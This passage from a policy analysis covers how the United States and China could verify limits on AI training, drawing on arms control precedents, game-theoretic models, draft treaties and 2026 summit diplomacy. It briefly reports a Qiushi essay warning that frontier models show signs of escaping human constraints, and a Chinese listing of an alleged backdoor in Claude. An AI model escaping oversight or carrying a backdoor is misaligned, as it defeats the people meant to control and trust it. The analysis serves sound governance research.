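- During an inspection on demand, the host can cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, but it has to address the inspectors' suspicions in some other way.
- The convention has a separate annex on protecting confidential information.

The companies also stood to gain from joining the convention. Governments that join restrict sales of certain chemicals to countries outside it, and the American industry association warned in the 1990s that its members could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. Most of these companies did not want to make weapons, so they lost very little from the ban itself.

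The chemical case is therefore a better model for a duty to declare training runs than for a cap, which would restrict AI companies' main business. It also suggests that governments should involve companies early, while the companies can still change how inspections are designed.

The convention has not settled every dispute over access. American law allows the president to refuse an inspection for national security reasons and bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. No government has ever used its right to demand an inspection of a suspicious site. Inspectors made about 240 routine visits to industrial sites a year in the late 2010s. With roughly 5,000 eligible sites, that averages one visit per site about every twenty years. That pace might suit factories that change slowly, but a developer could train several generations of models in a data centre between visits.

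Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to give the Biological Weapons Convention a similar system, with declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the inspections would fail to catch cheaters and would expose trade secrets and its own biodefence research.

The American argument was partly right. Daley points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and a small laboratory can clean up before inspectors arrive. Pharmaceutical companies saw a real risk to their secrets and little benefit. But the talks also failed partly because several countries, including China, wanted to use them to loosen Western export controls on biological equipment, and Washington refused. American limits on chip sales could bring the same dispute into negotiations on AI.

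### Two properties that decide how hard inspection is

Vaynman and Volpe explain much of this record with two variables. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how its makers develop it, where its owners put it, and how quickly they could convert it to the other use. When the uses are hard to tell apart, monitors need to see more.

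Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes inspection more dangerous, because a visit to check one activity also reveals others. The study codes 24 technologies, but counts some more than once because they changed over time, for a total of 29 cases.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970: few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: agreements with few or no inspections |
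| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: almost no working agreements |

Inspections can work even when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, as with nuclear energy. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside, but they learn little there about tanks, aircraft or the rest of the economy. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but they also thought inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb and did not need to be attacked. A country can therefore gain from being inspected if its rival might otherwise panic. This could apply to AI if either government feared that the other was close to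 a decisive breakthrough.

Space weapons fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", the worst case for arms control, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would expose sensitive information. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States said the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it, since a spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also damage one. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that nobody could verify a full ban and that inspections would reveal too much about American satellites.

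Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. They argue that military and civilian software can look the same, and that AI will be part of so many other systems that no government will let a rival examine it. They suggest that governments instead agree on behaviour, such as how they use AI, although a violation would then become visible only after it had done damage.

Their forecast is about controls on military uses of AI. A limit on the size of training runs would apply equally to military and civilian developers, so monitors would need to tell training from other work and large runs from small ones, rather than find out who a model was for. That is easier, but an operator can switch a cluster from a permitted job to a forbidden one within minutes, much faster than converting a factory.

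The answer also depends on what the treaty limits. A limit on large data centres would be in the same category as limits on warships, while a limit on what the chips compute would be much closer to the dead zone. Daley places frontier compute between missile silos and biotechnology, which seems about right.

Vaynman and Volpe's study cannot test this placement, because it leaves out both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. They say most of these would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no international agreement limits them. They do not count the lack of agreements as support for their theory, since governments may have had little reason to want limits.

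Both distinguishability and integration can change. Missiles became easier to distinguish when armies moved them into silos. Keeping AI facilities apart from sensitive equipment, as Harack and colleagues advise, would lower integration. But integration is rising as armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt commercial models, so this separation will become more expensive the longer governments wait.

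### Can political upheaval open the way?

Moscow refused inspectors in 1983 and accepted them in 1987, although the missiles were the same, so technology does not explain the change. Vaynman's book examines domestic politics as a possible explanation. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests make foreign governments less sure of what a country will do next. Vaynman finds that this uncertainty makes arms control agreements more likely, although most scholars associate it with conflict.

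Rivals that are almost certain the other would cheat don't sign agreements. If something makes them less certain, an agreement becomes a risk worth taking, but only with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman calls this "risking". Countries that expect each other to cooperate may have only an informal understanding. If they become less certain, they "hedge" by writing it down and adding light monitoring.

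To see how risking works, suppose a country gains 10 from an agreement if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the country loses 20 under light monitoring but 5 under intrusive monitoring, which would catch the cheater sooner. Intrusive monitoring also imposes a burden of 2, while light monitoring imposes none.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Value with light monitoring | Value with intrusive monitoring |
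|---|---|---|
| 90% | −17 | −5.5 |
| 50% | −5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 7 | 6.5 |

If the country thinks its rival is 90% likely to cheat, it prefers no agreement. If it thinks the chance is 50%, it would sign without needing to trust the new leader, but only with intrusive monitoring. If the secrets exposed by inspectors raised the burden of that monitoring from 2 to 3, the country would again prefer no agreement, even at 50%.

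To test the theory, Vaynman compiled a dataset of agreements between adversaries and compared pairs of countries that signed with pairs that did not. The book's measures of upheaval include changes of leader and cabinet, demonstrations, riots and strikes. Vaynman used statistical models to estimate whether upheaval made an agreement more likely and what kind of monitoring it included. An earlier version of the project, Vaynman (2014), covered agreements from 1816 to 2007 and found that leadership change and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other causes. The book adds case studies of the INF Treaty, the 1979 peace between Egypt and Israel, the 1999 Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan, and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal.

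The INF Treaty fits well with the idea that political uncertainty helps rivals reach agreements. Officials in Washington disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, while Gorbachev's advisers were writing memos about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections. But the Soviet Union also had a weak economy and a leader who wanted to spend less on weapons, and either could have led to a treaty without that uncertainty. The statistical results are better evidence than any single case, although they describe an average. Political upheaval is far more common than agreements are, so most upheavals don't lead to one.

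In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that opposed aims matter more than any of this. The United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while China and Russia want to replace it, so they share no idea of stability to write into a treaty. Trachtenberg cites the strategist Colin Gray's view that arms control works best when countries need it least. He also points out that Washington hoped the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences would make a build-up unnecessary, but the Soviet Union greatly expanded its nuclear forces afterwards.

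This is a good reason to doubt that an AI treaty would end the rivalry. But the United States and the Soviet Union had opposed aims in 1963, 1972 and 1987, and they still found particular weapons that both wanted to limit. Trachtenberg could answer that Soviet aims were changing by 1987, but American officials did not know that at the time, and the treaty they signed included monitoring that would have protected them if Gorbachev had been insincere. Opposed aims rule out an AI agreement only if the United States and China share no interests, and both have an interest in avoiding an AI catastrophe.

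If Vaynman is right, governments should have a monitoring plan ready before an opportunity arises. The next scheduled political changes are the Chinese Communist Party's congress in 2027 and the American presidential election in 2028. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so a change of leader there would create much more uncertainty than another change of party in the United States.

### China's own record with inspectors

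China has accepted international inspectors when the rules kept them away from its military secrets. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and later opened some civilian nuclear sites to the agency's inspectors. Because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which sites to offer, and the agency has inspected only a few. The arrangement excludes China's weapons sites. The United States has a similar arrangement, so neither country has accepted the scrutiny that the agency applies to states without nuclear weapons.

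China has accepted more inspection for chemical weapons. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared former weapons facilities and has received hundreds of inspections, many of them at private and state-owned chemical plants. China also had a particular reason to join, because the convention obliges Japan to destroy the large numbers of chemical shells its forces left in China during the Second World War.

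These inspectors work for an international organisation, which seems to matter to Beijing. In 1993 Washington insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Saudi officials searched the ship with American advisers present and found none, and the United States did not apologise. Three years later, in talks on a complete nuclear test ban, China opposed letting a country use its own intelligence to trigger an inspection. It eventually accepted a rule that 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve each inspection. China signed the treaty but, like the United States, has not ratified it.

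China would therefore probably prefer an international AI inspectorate to American inspectors, and would want limits on how the United States could use satellite evidence to demand an inspection. A strict voting rule for approving inspections would protect China from speculative ones but could also delay an urgent one.

China's record on nuclear forces is much less encouraging. It has repeatedly turned down American requests for arms control talks, arguing that the United States and Russia have far larger arsenals and should reduce them first. The American and Chinese governments held one round of preliminary talks in November 2023, but Beijing suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. In August 2025 it called a proposal for three-way talks with the United States and Russia unreasonable and unrealistic. Chatham House (2026) cites an estimate that China's arsenal doubled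 between 2020 and 2025.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that China may not consider limits until it has caught up with the United States. If Beijing takes the same view of AI, American export controls will delay the moment when it is ready to negotiate. China might still agree to declare training runs sooner than it would accept a cap, because declarations would expose its disadvantage without locking it in.

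Washington also has fewer working examples to offer Beijing than it once did. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, as Gabuev and Gottemoeller (2026) report. It had allowed each side 18 inspections a year, but the pandemic stopped them in 2020 and they never resumed. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. The Quincy Institute quotes President Trump's response in January: "If it expires, it expires." Trump said he wanted a better agreement that included "a couple of other players".

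## What can a legally binding treaty add?

Although New START was legally binding, Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, but no court or police force could make Russia resume inspections. An AI treaty would have the same weakness, so its value would depend on how much it changes each government's own reasons to comply.

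### What "binding" means

Once a state consents to a treaty, international law obliges the state to carry it out. A government cannot use its own national law to excuse a breach. If the breach is serious, the other side may suspend its own obligations. It may also retaliate in proportion, even with measures that would normally be illegal, such as withholding a benefit it had promised in another agreement.

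The violator's reputation may suffer too, although the United States signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union after Soviet breaches of two earlier agreements. The victim cannot count on a court to hear its case, because the International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority. The United States rejected the court's 1986 ruling on its actions in Nicaragua, and China rejected another tribunal's 2016 ruling on its claims in the South China Sea.

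Most arms control treaties let a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the INF Treaty required six months. The United States used such clauses to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019.

Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating, because the other side can restart its programme on the same day. In Gan's example, both countries would then get the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5, so neither gains by leaving unless its circumstances change. A notice period is still useful if inspectors stay until it ends, since a government that expels them early has openly broken the treaty.

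### Declarations and national laws

A political declaration is quicker to make than a treaty, and it can include serious monitoring. The 1986 Stockholm agreement on inspecting military exercises and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran were both political commitments. When the United States left the Iran deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, and Iran could not take back what they had learned.

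The two governments could also pass matching national laws, each limiting its own companies. Such laws can bind a company directly, which a treaty usually cannot do until a country writes it into national law. But either government could repeal its law without notice, and neither would have a right to inspect the other.

Nuclear testing shows that countries can exercise parallel restraint without a treaty in force. The last American test was in 1992 and China's last announced test was in 1996, although the test-ban treaty both signed has never taken effect. A worldwide sensor network built for the treaty already monitors for explosions, but the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it is in force.

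### Making sure that both join

Neither country wants to hold back alone. In Gan's example, a country that does so gets a payoff of 0.6, which is 0.4 less than in an open race. If its rival joins, it gets 0.64 more than in an open race, after paying for monitoring. A country that moved first would therefore need to be about 38% sure that its rival would follow. A treaty removes this risk if its obligations take effect for both countries on the same day, once both have ratified it.

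A badly chosen ratification condition can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The test-ban treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Eight of them never have, including the United States and China, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. If an AI treaty required ratification only by the United States and China, two countries could block it instead of 44.

A treaty can also divide the cost of monitoring unequally. If the leader expects to win 60% of control in a race, Gan's agreement lasts only until month 2.9, because the follower won't pay for enough monitoring. By month 6, enough monitoring to deter the follower costs each side about 1.50. The follower would pay at most 1.38, but the leader would pay up to 1.62 and could cover the follower's shortfall of 0.12. This would extend the agreement to about month 6.

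Starting in 1991, Congress financed work to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. Paying for monitoring equipment in China would be much harder to defend, because the former Soviet states were poor and no longer America's main rival.

### What would a penalty be worth?

In Gan's game, a cheater who is caught in time gets the race payoff and suffers no further punishment. A treaty could add a penalty, P. If d is the chance of catching a cheater in time, a country complies when

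(1 − d) × T + d × (R − P) ≤ C.

Rearranged, the detection chance needed is

d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R + P).

With T at 3.2, C at 2.5 and R at 1.0, this chance is 0.7/2.2, or 32%, without a penalty. If a detected cheater loses one more unit, it falls to 0.7/3.2, or 22%. The table converts these chances into monitoring costs, using the 12-month response window at the start of the pause.

| Penalty | Detection chance needed | Cost of monitoring | Left of the 1.5 gain |
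|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.94 |

With a penalty of one unit, the agreement could also hold with a response window as short as 4.4 months, instead of 6.9. That would move the last date at which it could be supported from month 18.9 to about month 30.6.

But a penalty of one unit is very large. It is two-thirds of everything a country gains from mutual restraint, and equal to the value Gan's example puts on survival apart from strategic control. A fine or a modest tariff would be closer to the second row, where almost nothing changes. The threat also has to be believable. If a cheater thinks there is only an even chance of facing a penalty of one, the threat deters no more than a guaranteed penalty of 0.5.

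A benefit reserved for treaty members, which a country loses if it is caught cheating, deters as much as a penalty of the same size and also gives the country a reason to join. If compliance brought each country an extra 0.5, the monitoring bill would fall to 0.68 and the gain from restraint would rise to 2.0. But someone has to supply the benefit. The United States could offer China chips, while China has no obvious equivalent to offer the United States.

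### Who could punish the United States or China?

The United States and China can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. Smaller countries could refuse to trade with a violator, but few would risk losing access to the American or Chinese market for long. That leaves the United States and China to punish each other's violations.

The United States and China can hurt each other with tariffs. In April 2025, American tariffs on most Chinese goods reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125%, but by mid-May the two governments had agreed to suspend most of these increases. Punishing such a large trading partner is expensive, and the partner can retaliate. A country that cheated on the treaty and expected a decisive lead in AI might also put up with tariffs until it had won.

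Negotiators could instead arrange a penalty that doesn't require a judge. Scher and colleagues mention "killswitches" that would let each country permanently shut down the other's monitored chips. They also suggest moving important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if their owner left the treaty. Such a penalty could plausibly be worth a whole unit. But it would also make a false alarm far more damaging, and each government would have to let its rival threaten computers that its economy increasingly depends on.

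### How the Montreal Protocol drew countries in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. It took effect only after at least eleven countries that together used two-thirds of the world's supply had ratified it. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later restrict other trade with them. As more countries joined, a country that stayed out lost more of its markets.

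Trade restrictions were not enough to persuade China and India, which wanted help paying to switch to other chemicals. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund for developing countries. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion, and every UN member state now belongs to the protocol.

Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites broader research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that the most effective treaties tend to deal with trade or finance and to include some means of enforcement.

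The same methods could bring other countries into an AI treaty. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so the United States and China could jointly refuse to supply any country that stayed out. These methods would work much less well on the United States and China, because no group of other countries could cut either one off from AI.

CFCs were easier to restrict than AI for other reasons too. American producers expected to sell substitutes, so they came to support limits, whereas AI companies have no substitute for better models. The United States expected to benefit from cutting CFCs even if other countries were slow to follow. A country that secretly made CFCs could profit from them but not use them to dominate its rivals.

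Even so, some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for about five years, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. China closed illegal producers and emissions fell, but no trade penalty followed. The scientists could detect the gas from outside the country because it had escaped into the air, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace.

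### Three draft agreements

Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement (November 2025), the United States and China would lead a halt to most frontier training. Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty (March 2025) would let developers continue unless tests showed that a model was too dangerous.

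| | US-China halt | Plan A | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | No training above 10^24 operations, or above 10^23 for further training of an existing model | A shared ceiling on capability that rises over time, then a pause at the level of top human experts | AI safety institutes choose a size above which models need audits |
| **Monitoring** | Inspectors from both countries approve each run above 10^22 in writing | Joint control of new chips, audited data centres and public research | Institutes test models during training, and cloud companies report customers' computing |
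| **Incentives** | Lower risk of catastrophe, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | An enforced tie for China; data centres, AI access and a share of new wealth for other countries | Trade and shared benefits |
| **Enforcement** | Sanctions first, then sabotage, seizure or military strikes | "Mutually assured compute destruction" | Each government pauses dangerous models in its own country |
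| **Political will** | Lacking today, so governments would build up to it in stages | Assumes an unusually wise American government | May require the public and politicians to see the risks differently |

The halt relies on a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues' draft requires both members to agree before the council acts, so either could block a short-notice inspection on its own territory and, apparently, a finding against itself. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it.

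Under the draft treaty, a country may act alone on "credible evidence" if the council is deadlocked, and the target should not treat a measured strike as aggression. It is hard to believe that a treaty would make a nuclear power accept an attack on its data centres. The draft also gives both governments all monitoring data unfiltered, which worsens the transparency-security trade-off.

A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable all its large groups of chips before it left. This would reassure its rival but make the treaty much harder to accept. The United States has the most chips, so it would lose the most by leaving.

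In Plan A, the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year." The five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months for which monitoring remains worthwhile in Gan's main example. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the full scenario, proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's computing if the deal collapses. This threat provides a penalty without requiring a court, but a frightened government might carry it out by mistake.

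The plan's monitoring depends on finding nearly every chip. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, the AI Futures Project expects the two countries to trace 98.5% of existing chips. The project calculates that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If China has between 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% would be about 22,000 to 42,000. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in roughly two to four months, although one such run might not be decisive. Tracing 98.5% would require much better records than outsiders have now, since estimates of China's smuggled chips alone differ by more than a million.

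A later post about further work on the scenario, *Plan A*, cites Tom Davidson's objection that the deal would leave "dry tinder". Both countries would own large amounts of compute that the deal kept out of frontier research, and they could redirect it quickly if the deal broke down. Limiting the chips themselves would reduce this danger but cost companies more.

Astral Codex Ten says China might agree because it shares some of America's worries and because a tie would be better than its current position behind the United States. Washington might refuse because a tie would end its lead. The scenario launched in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by making the American government wise through "narrative fiat". The post calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, though "plausible enough to aim for".

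The conditional treaty would be the easiest for companies to accept, because a developer could keep training larger models as long as they passed the tests. Its weak point is who does the testing. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that an institute may be able to carry out the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so institutes would have to accept each other's results. Washington would then have to trust a Chinese institute's judgement of a Chinese model, which is harder than trusting a count of chips that American inspectors could check themselves.

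### Could a treaty pass in Washington?

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 to 5 and the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26. In October 1999 it rejected the test-ban treaty by 51 to 48, leaving supporters 19 votes short. Opponents said the United States could not be sure of detecting other countries' tests and might need to test its own weapons to keep them reliable. Critics of an AI treaty could easily adapt both arguments.

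Congress can also approve an international agreement by ordinary legislation, which requires only a majority. Both houses did this in 1972 for the SALT I limits on missiles. In today's Senate, supporters would usually need 60 votes to end debate, seven fewer than for a treaty.

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, but they would still need Republican votes to approve a treaty. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. People who hold that view may still object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

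Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

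None of these proposals is law, and President Trump would have to sign any that passed. If one became law, the United States would gain the inspectors and legal powers it would need to carry out a treaty. China would also have some evidence that the US government could control American companies.

Only the president can negotiate a treaty and send it to the Senate, and Trump's term runs until January 2029. Recent presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. Beijing might therefore wait years for the United States to ratify a treaty and then see the next president withdraw.

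### Consent in Beijing

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party's leadership makes the decision. A treaty that Xi Jinping wanted would be very unlikely to fail, though the armed forces and security agencies could still object in private. A Chinese signature does not guarantee ratification. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it.

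The harder problem is whether anyone in China could report a violation by the government. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates much of the country's AI, is also an office of the Communist Party. Chinese courts also answer to the party, and journalists cannot freely investigate state secrets. If the leadership decided to cheat, a Chinese regulator could not stop it or warn the United States.

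Washington would want foreign inspectors in China to do some of the checking that courts, journalists and opposition politicians do in the United States. But a reciprocal treaty would give Chinese inspectors the same access to American sites. Americans could reasonably complain that they were accepting more intrusion than necessary because their own system already provides these checks, while China could answer that American agencies keep secrets too.

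### Should they start with something non-binding?

Many steps towards monitoring don't need a treaty. Harack and colleagues think research and policy changes now could reduce the costs and security worries of a later agreement. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much compute they use for capability research, safety research and serving customers, and let outside auditors check the figures. These reports would not satisfy a rival government, but they would give companies and auditors practice in reporting and checking compute use, which any cap would require.

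Waiting for better tools could also make a treaty less disruptive. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres, because the tools for checking what they do aren't ready. With working tools, the centres could stay open for permitted uses.

Even the draft for a complete halt leaves the binding agreement until its fourth stage. In the first two stages, the United States and China would make a joint declaration, exchange confidential information about their data centres each year, and notify each other before large training runs. They would then test the monitoring equipment while negotiating limits.

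The case for binding terms is strongest where a country gives up something it cannot recover. A government that lets inspectors into its data centres may permanently expose military secrets, and it would want more in return than a promise the next leader can easily drop. A treaty offers modest protections that a declaration usually lacks: a notice period, equal duties, and a ratification vote that makes leaving more awkward.

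It would therefore make sense for the terms to become more binding as the monitoring exposes more. The two governments could test equipment and exchange a few totals under a political declaration. They should settle the treaty's terms before inspectors enter working data centres, and the limits on training should begin only when monitoring does.

A binding agreement could take two treaties. The ozone agreements began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed its members to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol added the limits two years later. A similar AI convention could create a joint technical body and set a deadline for negotiating limits. It would be easier to ratify than a treaty with limits because it would not require either country to stop training models. But two years is a long time in AI, and both countries would keep adding chips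 while they negotiated.

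## How far have Washington and Beijing gone towards monitoring?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to set up a channel for reporting accidents to each other. Neither had agreed to declare its chips or training runs, admit inspectors or accept any other form of verification. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times during the year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments published different accounts, and only American officials, speaking afterwards, made the boldest claims.

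### Three meetings and two sets of accounts

The two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the agreement.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said much the same. The newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes him as saying that the talks would aim to stop powerful models spreading to "non-state actors",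 such as terrorists. That aim concerns third parties, so neither government would have to let the other check its own work.

Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the only written commitments on AI that appear in both governments' texts. Shortly before the visit, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent explained that "moving from opaque to more transparency" was very important, as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents among the results.

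The American text is almost the same but uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" instead of AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has proposed this replacement, which, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), simply means AI. The "SI Dialogue" is therefore not a negotiation about limiting AI far beyond human ability, although its name could suggest one.

China's account of the September meeting goes further than the American one. It says that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries can jointly prevent its misuse. Foreign Minister Wang Yi then said the leaders had agreed to prevent misuse, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither point appears in the American passage on AI or in China's list of eight results.

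On 12 November the governments were still developing the incident channel and planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a week later. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI, but it mentions neither guardrails nor any remarks on AI by Trump.

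On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

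Bessent's wording also leaves the pledge's scope unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him more fully, referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". An air-defence system that fired at incoming missiles on its own would break a pledge covering any military decision, but perhaps not one covering only major actions. Eight days later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

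| | Washington's written account | Beijing's written account | Only said aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | Nothing on AI | A government dialogue on AI | Bessent: keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| **Washington, September** | A dialogue and an incident channel | The same, plus human control and preventing misuse | Bessent: more transparency between the two countries |
| **Shenzhen, November** | Nothing on human control of military decisions | Xi's call for coordination and human control | Trump: "joint guardrails"; Bessent: humans in military decisions |

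Lonergan points out that the September measures have no enforcement or verification and are therefore not arms control. They are closer to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that helped rivals avoid a conflict neither wanted.

The incident channel is weaker than even a duty to declare large training runs. Governments would use it to report accidents only after they happened, and only if they chose to. The military pledge would also be hard to verify, because a foreign inspector who examined a weapon could not tell whether an officer would approve each strike. These commitments expose few secrets and give up little leverage, which is probably why both governments could accept them so quickly.

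### What each government says about restraint

Trump's main argument against restraint is that AI is a contest. Lonergan quotes him as saying, "whoever wins AI wins." In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports a warning that regulation could hamper innovation. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) adds that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

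These objections are to limits, and they apply less clearly to sharing information. Bessent's case for more transparency could support a duty to declare large training runs, since a declaration doesn't stop anyone from building a model. The administration has also accepted that AI creates security risks. According to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, it issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum in June that call for evaluating frontier models and cooperating more closely with companies. But in both documents the administration treats AI safety as a national security issue, which could make officials less willing to share test results with China.

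Beijing speaks more openly about danger. In July, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and said that AI must always be under human control. Each country could do all of this at home without admitting foreign inspectors. A government could also insist on human control while racing to build the world's most powerful AI. Lonergan notes that China considers AI's risks to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so "human control" may partly mean control by the party.

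In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

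The party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to officials, so an essay there is more significant than an academic's opinion, though it is not a negotiating position. If Xi shares this view, Beijing has more to gain from mutual restraint than its public diplomacy suggests. In Gan's model, though, an agreement requires both governments to see the danger, and Trump has not expressed a similar fear.

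Chinese officials talk about AI safety, but they also complain about American restrictions. According to Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Chinese suspicion of American software has also grown. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

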